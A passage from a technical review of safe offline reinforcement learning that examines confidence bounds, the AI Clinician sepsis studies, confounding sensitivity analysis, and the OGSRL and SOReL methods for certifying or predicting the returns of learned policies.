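The right-hand side is negative, so the theorem limits how much worse the new policy can be but does not guarantee an improvement. With γ = 0.9, m = 100 and δ = 0.05, setting N = 50 allows a loss of 3.9 times V_max, which is more than any policy could lose. Limiting the loss to a tenth of V_max would take about 76,000 records of every action that DPRL is allowed to choose. However, rarely visited states don't loosen the bound, no matter how many there are.

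Sharma and colleagues tested DPRL on a grid of 100 squares, using logs from a "careless" expert that acted perfectly except in a few squares, where it usually made the worst move. DPRL did better than the other methods in the worst 5% of results and about as well on average. A version for continuous states learned good policies for Atari games from 100,000 samples of an expert that made the worst move half the time.

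They then applied that version to records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure. DPRL was the only method whose policy had a higher estimated value than the clinicians' own, and it deferred to them more than 95% of the time. A doctor could review so few changes fairly easily, which may be the method's most useful feature. The estimate does not guarantee a real improvement, and unrecorded reasons for the clinicians' choices could have biased it. The researchers set N to 50 here, far too low for the theorem to give a useful bound at γ = 0.9. Later work has added other protections to safe policy improvement, including the shields that Galesloot and colleagues tested in 2026.

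### Choosing among candidates on the same log

A 95% bound holds for a single policy fixed in advance, but its error rate can exceed 5% when the policy is chosen for having the best bound among many. If an analyst tests 100 inadequate policies and each has a 5% chance of passing, about five will pass, and the one with the highest lower bound is likely to be badly overrated.

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* avoids selection bias by testing a single candidate on separate data. Alternatively, an analyst can fix a list of K candidates before looking at the log and allow each bound a failure probability of δ/K. The chance that any of the K bounds fails is then at most δ, so the analyst may choose freely among the policies that pass. The bounds loosen only modestly because they depend on K through a logarithm. For example, at δ = 0.05, going from two candidates to 1,000 raises the factor ln(2K/δ)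 from 4.4 to 10.6. The guarantee doesn't cover a policy that a learner produced from the same log, since that policy wasn't on the list.

Confidence bounds computed from logged decisions are easy to misapply. SEA trains its new policy on the same log it uses to compute the bounds, but its safety proof applies a bound that assumes the policy was chosen independently of the data. The claimed probability of 1 − 2δ is therefore doubtful unless the algorithm evaluates each policy on separate data. The proof also covers only a single point in time, whereas SEA checks at every round whether to replace its current policy.

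*High Confidence Policy Improvement* also gave an incorrect limit, 2δ, on the probability of accepting an unsafe policy over k rounds of updates. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected the limit to kδ, or 1 if that is smaller. With δ = 0.05 and ten rounds, the corrected limit is 50%, compared with 10% in the original paper.

### Certifying a limit on rare bad outcomes

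The bounds so far concern average returns, but regulators often care more about how often something goes badly wrong. *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification* (Bourigault and Bourigault, October 2026) studies limits on an upper tail quantile. Requiring the 99th percentile of a loss to be at most τ is the same as requiring the loss to exceed τ in at most 1% of cases, but it does not limit how large the loss can be in those cases.

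The result covers one decision per request, not sequences of decisions. Bourigault and Bourigault tested it on language-model routing, where a policy chooses which model answers each request and the loss is the cost or the number of tokens used. They use importance weighting to estimate how often a candidate policy would exceed the limit, then add a margin from the empirical Bernstein inequality to get an upper bound. A candidate passes if this bound is no higher than the permitted rate. If none passes, the method returns "inconclusive".

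To find out how much data this takes, they analyse a family of problems in which each candidate always takes its own action and the old policy takes each of these actions with probability 1/W. There are K candidates, u is the permitted exceedance rate, and the safe candidate's true rate is u minus a margin γ (not the discount factor here). The procedure should pass an unsafe candidate with probability at most δ and miss the safe one with probability at most β. Any valid method then needs at least

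W·u·H / (16γ²)

logged requests, and the empirical Bernstein method succeeds with

32·W·u·ln(2K/δ*) / γ²,

where δ* is the smaller of δ and β/2, and H is a measure of how reliably the method must tell a safe candidate from an unsafe one.

As an example, suppose the limit is 1%, the old policy takes the two candidates' actions equally often (W = K = 2), the margin is 0.005, δ = 0.05 and β = 0.1. H is about 2.4, so about 120 requests are necessary. About 112,000 are sufficient.

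Nearly all of this gap comes from constants in the proofs. The 32 in one formula and the 1/16 in the other account for a factor of 512, and the different logarithmic terms account for a further factor of 1.8. Both formulas depend on W, u and γ in the same way. As with Li and colleagues' theorem on fixed datasets, the rate is well established but the numerical value is not.

The lower figure is certainly too small to plan with, because each action appears only about 60 times in a log of 120 requests. An action with a true exceedance rate of 1.5% would show no exceedances in about 40% of such logs. The upper figure is probably too large, because in simulations of the same family the empirical Bernstein method reached a 90% success rate with about five times W·u·ln(K/δ)/γ² requests. If that multiple holds here, the method needs around 15,000 requests.

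An inconclusive result means that the log has not shown that the candidate meets the limit. Suppose a candidate exceeds the budget in 0.5% of requests, half the permitted 1%, and the log reflects this exactly. With 5,000 requests in the example above, the upper bound is 1.3%, so the result is inconclusive. With 20,000 requests, the bound is 0.8% and the same policy passes. An unsafe policy could also have produced the inconclusive result, so the operator should keep the present policy and, if possible, collect more data.

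Poor record-keeping can also make a test inconclusive. Suppose a monitoring system stores which action it took only when a request stays within budget. The log then contains the number of failures but not which action caused each one. In the example, no method could certify the safe candidate from such records with fewer than about 23,500 requests, and the number proven to be sufficient rises to about 17 million. For a fixed list of candidates, the original certificate can be recovered by also storing two totals for each candidate: the sum of the weights and the sum of their squares.

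The choice of certificate changed which policy could be deployed on RouterBench, a set of 36,481 prompts with answers from five language models. With 32 candidates, a 5% exceedance limit and 3,640 logged requests, the full certificate always approved a policy, and the deployed policies had an average quality of 0.607. The certificate based on in-budget records almost always fell back on the reference policy, with a quality of 0.305. None of the valid methods approved an unsafe policy in the main study. In a separate simulation, a rule that ignored the number of candidates did so in about 10% of runs, twice the permitted rate.

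Bourigault and Bourigault also tested a certificate that a selected policy would exceed its token budget on at most 9.7% of mathematics problems. On 2,000 held-out problems, the policy exceeded it on 102, or 5.1%. This supports the method for a similar mix of problems. In medicine, the closest match would be a single choice such as a starting dose, because the theorem does not cover a pump's 480 linked decisions a day.

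### What has to be true for the bound to hold

Importance weighting requires the old policy's probability for every logged action. A computer that randomizes its choices can record these probabilities, but doctors don't choose treatments with stated probabilities. An analyst can estimate them from the records, but small errors multiply over a run. If the estimates are half the true values at each of 20 decisions, the weight is about a million times too large. Hanna and colleagues suggest that a learned model may be the only way to get an interval when the old policy is unknown. The interval then depends on the model instead.

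The log must also cover the new policy's actions, a condition statisticians call overlap. A pump algorithm that always computes the same dose from the same readings fails this requirement wherever the new policy would choose a different dose. If returns are scaled to be non-negative, Thomas and colleagues' lower bound is still valid, but it may be close to zero because the log has no runs with the new doses. Partial overlap requires more data. On RouterBench, certifying a 1% limit took about 8,600 requests when the old policy always chose among the five models at random, and about 50,000 when it did so only a fifth of the time. A pump maker could create overlap by adding small random variations to doses, within a range doctors consider safe, but could then certify only policies that stay within that range.

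These bounds assume that the environment stays the same after deployment. Thomas and colleagues warn that their guarantees are only approximate if it doesn't, and note that companies often retrain advertising policies every day for this reason. Wang and colleagues point out that a medical log may come from younger and healthier patients than those who later receive the treatment. Their method can allow for a limited change, but someone has to specify the limit in advance, and the old records can't show how different the new patients will be.

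## Retrospective studies of sepsis treatment policies

Sepsis research shows the problems that an incomplete medical log can cause. In sepsis, a severe infection leads to life-threatening organ failure. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure, but the doses they give vary widely. In 2018 a team led from Imperial College London reported that the AI Clinician, a treatment policy learned from hospital records, had a reliably higher estimated value than the doctors' own treatment.

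### Building the AI Clinician

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, developed the policy on 17,083 intensive-care admissions to a Boston teaching hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 hospitals across the United States. They divided up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour steps and described each step by 48 variables, such as vital signs, laboratory results and earlier illnesses. A clustering algorithm then grouped similar steps into 750 states.

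For each of the two treatments, the policy could choose no dose or one of four dose bands, which made 25 combinations. The only reward came at the end of the record and was +100 if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 if not. The researchers counted how often each combination led from one state to another, left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, and computed the best policy for the resulting model.

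They did this 500 times, each time learning a policy from a random 80% of the Boston patients and evaluating it on the rest. They evaluated each policy with weighted importance sampling, which divides by the average weight to reduce variance but adds some bias. They then used a bootstrap to calculate a 95% lower bound for each policy and kept the policy with the highest bound. When they built enough models, that bound exceeded the doctors' 95% upper bound, even on the estimate most favourable to the doctors.

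The condition about building enough models is a weakness, because picking the highest of many bounds favours overrated policies. Testing the chosen policy on data from other hospitals was a sensible protection against this. In those data, the doctors' policy had a median estimated value of 56.9 (interquartile range 54.7 to 58.8), and the AI Clinician's policy had one of 84.5 (84.3 to 87.7). These ranges cover only the middle half of the bootstrap estimates, so they are much narrower than 95% intervals would be.

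### Too few matching patients

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues had warned about such estimates a few months earlier in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018). Komorowski, Celi and Faisal co-wrote both that paper and the AI Clinician paper. The experiments used 19,275 patients from the same Boston database and the same kind of dose choices, so they are evidence about the method rather than about the final AI Clinician policy.

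Gottesman and colleagues point out that, with up to 20 decisions per patient, very few records match a policy that recommends one action per state, so most get zero weight. To avoid this, Komorowski and colleagues softened their policy, giving the recommended action a probability of 99% and the other 24 actions the remaining 1%.

Softening keeps every patient in the calculation, but those whose treatment matches the policy at every step still dominate the result. If the 1% is shared equally among the other actions and the doctors were equally likely to choose any action, a single departure from the policy divides a patient's weight by about 2,400. In the test hospitals, doctors gave close to the suggested amount of fluid about 36% of the time. If that were an independent chance at each of 14 steps, one patient in 1.6 million would match at every step. The real share must be higher, because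 doses tend to persist from step to step and the policy only chooses among broad bands. Even so, the 79,073 admissions contain far less evidence about this policy than one would expect from so large a sample.

Gottesman and colleagues compared four forms of importance weighting on 50 random splits of their data. Returns had to lie between −100 and 100, but estimates from the two unweighted forms varied by many orders of magnitude more than that. A weighted form that also used a learned model made the learned policy look better than the doctors, but this possible advantage disappeared with a weighted form that used no model.

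They also showed how to convert a policy's value into an approximate death rate, which makes the AI Clinician's score easier to judge. With the AI Clinician's discount factor of 0.99 and about 14 steps per patient, a death rate of m gives a value of roughly 0.87 × (100 − 200m). The doctors' value of 56.9 then implies a death rate of 17%, close to the actual 16.4% hospital mortality in the test data. The AI Clinician's value of 84.5 implies a death rate between 1% and 2%.

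New doses of two familiar treatments would have to prevent about nine in ten deaths from sepsis. This figure is rough because it assumes that records are equally long under both policies, but a benefit that large is very hard to believe. Komorowski and colleagues note that 10 to 15 years of attempts to reduce sepsis mortality with new treatments had failed.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied to critics in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They acknowledge that off-policy evaluation is very difficult, but describe their method as arguably the state of the art. They cite Hanna and colleagues, among others, for the view that bootstrap intervals are safe enough for health care, although Hanna and colleagues prefer guaranteed bounds when safety requirements are strict and there is enough data.

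### Probabilities that nobody recorded

The AI Clinician's score also relied on estimates of how likely doctors were to choose each dose. *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019), a survey of the field, says the quality of off-policy evaluation depends critically on such estimates.

To test how much the estimates of the doctors' probabilities mattered, Komorowski and colleagues held the AI Clinician's policy fixed and estimated those probabilities from 500 different clusterings of the patients. The policy's lower bound exceeded the doctors' upper bound in 66.4% of cases, so about a third of the estimates did not support the main claim. In the original paper, they responded that their selection procedure discards models with low scores. This explains why such estimates did not affect the final choice, but it gives no reason to think the estimates were wrong.

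The clustering also affects the recommendations. When Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups and repeated the process from different random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the first one on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 groups, agreement with the original policy fell to 14%. Two policies that picked among 25 actions at random would agree 4% of the time. A patient's recommended dose can therefore depend heavily on the programmer's arbitrary choice of starting point or number of groups.

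### Policies that withhold treatment

Gottesman and colleagues also noticed that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients receive aggressive treatment, and many die anyway. The training data therefore contain many poor results from aggressive treatment and almost no results from minimal treatment, so a learning algorithm may estimate that minimal treatment is better.

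Jeter et al. (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, found that in most of the evaluations they examined, a policy of giving nobody fluids or vasopressors scored higher than the doctors. They argued that the distortion behind this result could also explain the AI Clinician's high score.

Komorowski and colleagues reply that a no-drug policy can only match patients who received no drugs, and that these patients are the healthiest. They argue that the AI Clinician is very different because it would have given vasopressors 30% of the time in the test hospitals, compared with 17% for doctors. They also limited it to doses that doctors had used reasonably often. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the training patients had received the dose it recommends.

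This is a good answer to the charge that the AI Clinician simply withholds treatment, but the figures are averages over all patients, so they don't show what the policy does for the sickest. The answer also includes an admission that the estimator can rank a plainly dangerous policy above the doctors. The AI Clinician's score came from the same estimator, so trusting that score requires some other justification.

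Jeter et al. also asked how well the underlying model fits the data. In response, Komorowski and colleagues simulated 2.5 million patient histories, and the model predicted a mortality of 22.47%, compared with an actual 22.5%. But the simulated patients received the doctors' doses, so the agreement shows that the model reproduces mortality under existing care, where it has the most data. It does not show whether the model can predict the effects of different care.

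Jeter et al.'s attempt to reproduce the work also had weaknesses. It used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments. Komorowski and colleagues fairly object that this leaves out the decision whether to start a drug at all. In their reply, they also call the AI Clinician "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device that directly recommends doses, so the two sides are closer on deployment than the tone of the exchange suggests.

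### A hidden reason for the dose

As further evidence, the AI Clinician paper reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were closest to the recommended ones. But a patient can receive far less than recommended only if the recommended dose is large, and patients with large recommended doses are likely to be severely ill. A patient who received much more than recommended may have been getting worse in a way that was not recorded. Either could produce the pattern even if the recommended doses were no better than the actual ones.

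An unobserved confounder is a factor that affects both the treatment and the outcome but is missing from the log. Suppose 1,200 patients have identical records, but half look worse at the bedside, and doctors give those patients a high dose more often.

| Appearance at the bedside | Dose | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | High | 400 | 160 | 40% |
| Worse | Low | 200 | 100 | 50% |
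| Better | High | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| Better | Low | 400 | 40 | 10% |

The high dose saves lives in both groups. If everyone received it, 22.5% would die, compared with 30% if everyone received the low dose. But an analyst who cannot see the first column finds 170 deaths among 600 high-dose patients (28%) and 140 among 600 low-dose patients (23%). Importance weighting gives the same two figures, so the low dose looks better by that method too.

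No statistical test on the logged patient data can rule out confounding by unrecorded variables. Gottesman and colleagues therefore advise asking clinicians whether the recorded variables include everything that matters for the treatment decision.

### How much hidden influence a result can survive

An analyst can instead ask how strong a hidden influence would have to be to overturn the conclusion. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2019) measures this strength by Γ, the largest factor by which the hidden fact can change the odds of one action against another. If nothing hidden affects the choice, Γ = 1. In the example, the odds of a high dose are 2 to 1 for patients who look worse and 1 to 2 for those who look better, so Γ = 4.

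For a chosen Γ, the method finds the highest and lowest policy values consistent with the log. For the policy of giving everyone the low dose, the log contains the outcomes of the 600 patients who received it, of whom 23% died. Nobody knows how the other 600 would have fared on that dose. With Γ = 4, their odds of dying could be between a quarter and four times those of the patients who received it, so their death rate could be between 7% and 55%. Averaging the two halves gives a death rate of 15% to 39% for the policy.

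The same calculation gives 19% to 45% for the high dose. Each interval contains the true death rate for its dose, but the intervals overlap, so we cannot tell from the log which dose is better. The low dose's apparent advantage disappears once Γ reaches about 1.3, which corresponds to a hidden sign that moves the chance of a high dose from 47% to 53%.

Namkoong and colleagues also consider a cruder bound, which in this example multiplies the low-dose death rate by Γ. This bound allows a death rate of up to 93%, so it is barely informative.

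Hidden facts that influence treatment bias the evaluation much more when doctors make repeated decisions. In one example from Namkoong and colleagues, treatment has no effect, and a hidden fact that is true of half the patients determines both the outcome and how often doctors treat. With Γ = 1.3, always treating appears to succeed 53% of the time with one decision and 86% with 14, though the true rate is 50%. Namkoong and colleagues conclude that off-policy evaluation is almost always unreliable when hidden facts affect every decision, so their method assumes that only one decision is affected.

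The method was tested on a sepsis simulator, without real patient records. The test compared giving antibiotics at the start with not giving them, and each simulated patient then had at most five decision steps. The simulated doctors gave antibiotics 69% of the time when a hidden variable was high and 31% when it was low, which corresponds to Γ = 5. The conclusion that antibiotics were better held for any assumed Γ up to 5.6 with this method, but only up to 1.75 with the cruder bound.

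That result is encouraging for a single, well-defined decision, but it doesn't extend to the AI Clinician. Doctors adjust fluids and vasopressors every few hours, partly based on what they see at the bedside, so facts missing from the records could influence every step. Namkoong and colleagues also found that beyond ten steps the log contained too little overlap for good estimates, and the Boston records average about 14 steps. Even for one decision, someone has to judge from medical knowledge how large Γ might be.

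### OGSRL and the 78% figure

Some later work is narrower, such as the OVISS study (Kalimouttou et al., JAMA, 2025), which used reinforcement learning to study when to start the vasopressor vasopressin in septic shock. Giving the learner fewer choices makes the learning problem easier but can also distort it. When Gottesman and colleagues let a learner decide only whether to put patients on a ventilator, it chose ventilation much more often than doctors did, apparently because it had no other treatment to choose for patients who needed care. The excess disappeared when they added fluids and vasopressors to the choices.

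Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, kept both fluids and vasopressors and constrained the policy instead. Their method, OGSRL, learns a model of how patients respond and then looks for the policy with the highest return under two kinds of constraint:

- The policy must rarely reach combinations of patient state and dose that are unlike those in the log. A classifier, which they call a guardian, decides what counts as unlike.
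- The expected failure cost must stay within a budget. In the sepsis experiment, the cost concerned blood oxygen saturation below 92% and urine output below 0.5 ml per kilogram of body weight per hour.

Pessimistic learners already avoid unfamiliar doses. The guardian also accounts for where a series of familiar doses may lead, since doses that are each ordinary for the patient's condition at the time can still end in a condition that the log doesn't cover.

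The main theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − 2β − 4δ, the policy meets the safety limits and its value is within

εᵣ + 2εₖ + 2ε_H

of the best policy that meets them. Here β is the accepted chance of leaving the well-recorded region within H steps, and δ is the chance of a statistical error. The three terms cover imperfect optimisation, errors in the learned model, and what happens when the policy strays from the data after step H. This is a regret bound, with the best safe policy as the yardstick. In their abstract, Yan and colleagues more cautiously describe the yardstick as the best policy that the data support. That is easier to accept, because no log can rule out a better treatment that doctors never tried.

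The theorem does not yield a useful number for sepsis. Part of the model error grows in proportion to

√(ln(1/δ) / (N·h²⁸)),

where N is the number of records and h is a smoothing width. The exponent is 28 because the model has to relate 13 patient variables and two doses to the next values of the same 13 variables. With δ = 0.05, h = 0.5 and the largest N the dataset could supply, about 380,000, this comes to 46 before multiplication by further constants. A larger h reduces it but increases another part of the error. The experiment also replaced the classifier in the proof with a simpler approximation, so the theorem certifies a somewhat different method from the one they tested.

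The experiment used 18,923 intensive-care stays from the same Boston database. Estimated mortality was 1.38% under OGSRL, 78% lower than the 6.32% under standard care. To get these figures, Yan and colleagues started from the recorded condition of real patients and let the policy choose a dose. A nearest-neighbour model then predicted the next condition from similar past cases. They repeated this for up to 20 four-hour steps and counted how many simulated patients reached a state labelled as death.

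OGSRL also learned its policy inside a nearest-neighbour model of the same records. If such a model overestimates the benefit of certain doses, the learned policy will tend to choose them, and the evaluation is likely to score the policy too highly as a result. The reported standard deviation of 0.48 percentage points doesn't reflect this risk, because it only measures variation over five repetitions of the procedure. Unrecorded reasons for the doctors' doses would bias the training and the evaluation in the same direction.

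The simulation also stops after 80 hours at most, so a treatment that only postponed deaths beyond the fourth day could score very well. This limit may also be why the simulation's figure for standard care is so low. In the AI Clinician's Boston cohort, 18.9% of patients died within 90 days.

The evidence that the guardian works within the simulation is better. Adding it raised the same learner's agreement with doctors' doses from almost zero to 55%, and its reward from about a tenth of that of standard care to 51% above standard care. The effect on estimated mortality was less consistent. When Yan and colleagues added the guardian to two existing methods that already avoided unfamiliar doses, estimated mortality rose slightly, from 4.9% to 5.5% and from 4.8% to 5.2%.

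None of these percentages describes patients whom OGSRL treated. In a randomised trial, researchers would assign the policy's doses at random, so patients who looked worse at the bedside would be about equally common in both groups. The researchers would also count actual deaths.

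## Benchmark tests of return predicted from learned models

Researchers can check OGSRL's predicted mortality only by treating patients. In a benchmark, they can predict a policy's return from logged data, then run the policy in a simulator and compare the two. Fellows and colleagues did this for SOReL, a method that learns several models of the environment and uses them both to train a policy and to predict its return. The predictions were fairly accurate for simulated robots, but they are estimates, and the accompanying theorem gave a useful bound for only one of the five test tasks.

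### Hidden tuning

Researchers often tune supposedly offline methods by running policies in the target environment to compare settings such as the size of a neural network or the penalty for unfamiliar actions. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* that many papers do not count these runs. They contrast this tuning with the zero-shot setting, in which the researcher trains one policy from the log and deploys it without earlier trials or later adaptation.

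Suppose a team tries 20 settings for an insulin doser and runs each resulting policy on patients ten times. It would carry out 200 patient runs before the first official one, 190 of them with policies it then rejected. Methods that learn a model of the environment often also benefit from copying the simulator's exact rule for when a run ends, such as when a robot falls. Using such a rule for a patient would require knowing in advance exactly which states are fatal.

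The hidden runs also make published scores hard to compare, because some teams try more settings than others. Many papers use a different range of settings for each task, which Jackson and colleagues regard as proposing a different method each time. They want researchers to fix one range for all tasks and report performance against the number of trial runs.

In their own tests, they trained 20 policies per method and drew eight at random. A selection algorithm then chose which policy to run next, favouring those that had done well or had been run only a few times. Each trial gave one noisy return, as it would in practice. They repeated the procedure 500 times to measure how good the selected policy was after any given number of trials. The results after the first few trials matter most when the policies are tested on patients.

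The choice of settings can make a large difference. On one log from Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, Fellows and colleagues found that regret on a normalised scale averaged 0.76 across four algorithms and all their settings, but was 0.20 for the best combination. A zero-shot operator has to find a similarly good combination without running any of them.

### How SOReL predicts a return

SOReL needs only logged transitions, and works in four steps.

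1. Train an ensemble of neural networks on the log. Each network predicts the reward and the next state from the present state and action, and also how much they vary at random. The networks start from different random weights, so they should agree where data are plentiful and differ where data are scarce.
2. Treat the ensemble as an approximate posterior, the range of environments that are still plausible given the log. One network might predict that a unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose by 30 mg/dl, and another that it lowers it by 50.
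3. Train a policy on simulated runs, each in a network picked at random. The policy has to do well on average across the networks. It also has a memory of the run so far, so it can adjust to the environment it seems to be in.
4. Run the finished policy many times across the ensemble. The median return is the prediction, and a wide spread of returns is a warning that the prediction may be unreliable.

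SOReL also selects its settings from the log alone. It first chooses the network settings using a measure of the networks' accuracy, then chooses the policy-training settings that give the highest predicted return. Choosing by predicted return favours policies whose return the models overestimate, and so does training and evaluating a policy in the same models. OGSRL has the same weakness, but the SOReL researchers could find out how much it mattered.

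### Waiting for a low estimated regret

The 2025 preprint used the prediction to decide when to deploy. Fellows and colleagues estimated regret as

estimated regret = (highest return in the log) − (median simulated return).

With SOReL, the operator sets a limit on regret and deploys the policy only if its estimated regret is within that limit. Otherwise, the operator can change the models or settings, or add more logged data, and try again. On Walker2d, every combination of policy-training settings gave an estimated regret above 0.6. The researchers took this to mean that a practitioner should improve the models or collect more data rather than deploy.

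The highest return in the log is a poor substitute for the value of the best policy. In the insulin example from the start of this report, the best doser had a value of −40 and the new one −55, so the true regret was 15. If the old algorithm's best logged run had a return of −50, the estimated regret would be 5, and the new doser would pass a threshold of 10. A log of mediocre treatment therefore makes the threshold easier to meet, while a single lucky run would make it harder.

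The median also hides bad outcomes. If nine of 20 equally plausible models predicted severe hypoglycaemia and the other 11 predicted excellent control, the median return would be excellent. The preprint considers more cautious choices, including the lowest return across the ensemble, but favours the median because it is less conservative and less sensitive to outliers. The median makes sense for predicting average performance, but a low percentile seems a better basis for deciding whether to deploy a controller whose failure could kill someone.

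Each new attempt also raises the chance of a falsely low estimate of regret. The journal version replaces the fixed threshold on estimated regret with a predicted return and several diagnostic measures, and the operator judges whether they are good enough.

### Posterior information loss

To tune the networks, SOReL uses the posterior information loss (PIL), which measures how far the ensemble's predictions are from the true environment. For a policy π, it is

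I(π) = average of KL(P*(s, a) ‖ P_θ(s, a)),

where P* is the true distribution of the reward and next state, and P_θ is the distribution that network θ predicts. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the information lost by using one distribution in place of another. It is zero if the two are identical. The average covers all the networks and the states and actions that π would meet in the true environment. It gives more weight to states early in a run, because an error there affects every later prediction.

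If the predictions follow normal distributions with the correct variance σ², the loss splits into two parts:

I(π) = model error + predictive variance.

The model error is the squared difference between the ensemble's average prediction and the true average outcome, divided by 2σ². The predictive variance is the average squared difference between each network's prediction and the ensemble's average, also divided by 2σ².

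Suppose a patient's next glucose reading has a mean of 120 mg/dl and a standard deviation of 10. Five networks predict 112, 115, 118, 121 and 124, which average 118. The model error is 2²/200 = 0.02. The predictive variance is 18/200 = 0.09, so the loss is 0.11.

SOReL searches for settings that make the total small and the two parts roughly equal. If the networks all predicted between 104 and 106, their predictive variance would be close to zero but their model error would be above 1. Their predictions would be similar but wrong, so the narrow spread of simulated returns would be misleading. Fellows and colleagues call the loss calibrated when the two parts are close, and treat the predicted return as potentially unreliable otherwise.

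### From information loss to regret

Theorem 1 of the journal version turns the loss into a bound on regret:

Regret ≤ 2R_max · max over π of √(1 − exp(−I(π)/(1 − γ))).

R_max is the largest regret that the range of rewards allows, and γ is the discount factor.

The proof starts by comparing two values for each policy: J(π), its true value, and Ĵ(π), its average value across the models. SOReL's policy, π̂, is meant to have the highest Ĵ, so Ĵ(π*) ≤ Ĵ(π̂), and therefore

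J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The first bracket is how much the models underestimate the best policy's return, and the second is how much they overestimate the deployed policy's return. Each is at most the largest error for any policy, which gives the factor of 2. The rest of the proof bounds that error by summing the information lost at each step of a run. The sum produces the factor 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99.

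Regret cannot exceed R_max, so the bound is useful only if the square root is below one half. At γ = 0.99, this requires a loss below about 0.003. To guarantee regret of at most 10% of R_max, the loss must be at most about 0.000025. Higher discount factors require even smaller losses.

| Discount factor | Bound is uninformative above this loss | Loss needed for regret within 10% of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
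| 0.99 | 0.0029 | 0.000025 |
| 0.995 | 0.0014 | 0.000013 |
| 0.998 | 0.0006 | 0.000005 |

In the glucose example, the loss of 0.11 is nearly 40 times too high for the bound to be informative at γ = 0.99. The networks' predictions would have to be within about 0.8 mg/dl of the true average, even though individual readings vary by 10 mg/dl. They would have to be within 0.07 mg/dl for the bound to guarantee a regret within 10% of the maximum. These limits apply to the typical error when the model predicts only glucose. If it predicts several quantities, the errors for all of them must together stay within the same total.

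The preprint reports a non-trivial bound only for Pendulum, a task with few variables and a discount factor of 0.995, compared with 0.998 for the other tasks. Fellows and colleagues attribute the failures partly to the difficulty of learning accurate models of more complex systems, which they regard as a separate problem. Better models would tighten the bound, but for now the team considers it too conservative and relies on the median.

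Theorem 2 is the rate theorem mentioned at the start of this report. In the journal version, for a model with d parameters and a sufficiently large number N of logged transitions,

expected regret ≤ 2R_max · √(1 − exp(−C·d/((1 − γ)N))).

This is not a certificate because the constant C is unknown. The theorem statement in the preprint gives a different formula, which does not approach zero as N grows, but the proof ends with the formula above.

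With C set to 1, γ = 0.99 and a model of 10,000 parameters, the bound becomes informative at about 3.5 million transitions, or 20 patient-years of insulin-pump data. Guaranteeing a regret of at most 10% of the maximum takes about 400 million transitions, or 2,300 patient-years. Fellows and colleagues note that many parameters may be redundant, which would lower the real requirement, but that people usually can't tell in advance how many matter.

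More data cannot correct for a model class that does not fit the system. An extension of the theorem adds one term for the information that even the best available model would lose, and another for a policy slightly worse than the best one in the ensemble. With C = 1 and γ = 0.99, an information loss of 0.003 would keep the bound uninformative however large the log became.

### Measuring the loss from a log

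Fellows and colleagues describe the PIL as computable from offline data alone. However, Theorem 1 uses the largest loss over all policies, and each policy's loss depends on the states and actions it would encounter in the true environment. The researchers instead measure model error on logged data. If the old pump algorithm never gave a large dose at night, the measured error can be tiny even when the models are badly wrong about such doses. Putting the measured loss into Theorem 1 would then give an invalid certificate.

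Restricting the calculation to the deployed policy would not solve the problem, because the first bracket in the proof depends on how well the models predict the best policy's return. The log may contain no data on what that policy would do and, as with the theorems on coverage, nobody has identified which policy it is.

Random variation makes the loss even harder to measure for patients. The log records one noisy outcome per step, but the formula uses the true average outcome. Even a perfect model would have a measured squared error of about σ² for each predicted quantity, which adds 0.5 to the apparent loss after division by 2σ². An analyst could subtract the 0.5, but a 1% error in the estimate of σ² would shift the result by 0.005, more than the entire loss allowed at γ = 0.99.

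### Predicted and actual returns

The theorem does not certify the median, so the evidence for it comes from experiments. Fellows and colleagues tested SOReL in simulation on two simple tasks and three robots (Half-Cheetah, Hopper and Walker2d). They gave SOReL progressively larger parts of each log, predicted the return of the resulting policy, and then ran that policy in the simulator to get the true return. They ran each test with three random seeds.

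The tests used a simplified version of the method. To save computing time, the researchers kept the network settings fixed as the data grew, although in practice an operator should retune them each time. They tuned the policy-training settings for only one seed and one log size.

They compared SOReL with fitted Q-evaluation, a common form of off-policy evaluation. It trains a function Q to predict the return from each state and action if the new policy takes over afterwards. For each logged transition, the training target is

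r + γ · Q(next state, the new policy's action there).

Training repeats with updated targets until the predictions settle. The estimated value is the average of these predictions over the starting states. Like other methods that fit such a function, this method can be badly wrong about actions that are rare in the log.

| Task | SOReL's average error | Fitted Q-evaluation's average error |
|---|---|---|
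| Half-Cheetah | 120 | 470 |
| Hopper | 70 | 550 |

The Half-Cheetah figures cover only the log sizes for which SOReL's loss was calibrated. They exclude the cases where SOReL was most likely to be wrong, though an operator would know to disregard those predictions too. For the comparison, the researchers removed the policy's memory because fitted Q-evaluation cannot handle it. The preprint reports a return of just under 2,500 for a full Half-Cheetah run with a SOReL policy. If the errors are on the same scale, an error of 120 is about 5% of that return.

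When the loss was calibrated, the true return consistently fell within the range of simulated returns. With little data, SOReL tended to underestimate the return. This is encouraging, since training and testing a policy in the same models could easily have led to overestimates. SOReL also found good policies. On part of the Half-Cheetah log, its policy earned nearly 1.5 times the return of the best policy used to collect the data.

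But five tasks with three seeds each give at most 15 independent tests, because results for different amounts of data from the same log are closely related. If the true return fell outside the range in one case out of ten, the chance of seeing no such case in 15 tests would still be about 21%. The results support using SOReL to predict returns on similar robot tasks, but they do not establish how often its predictions would be badly wrong.

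### Choosing settings for other methods

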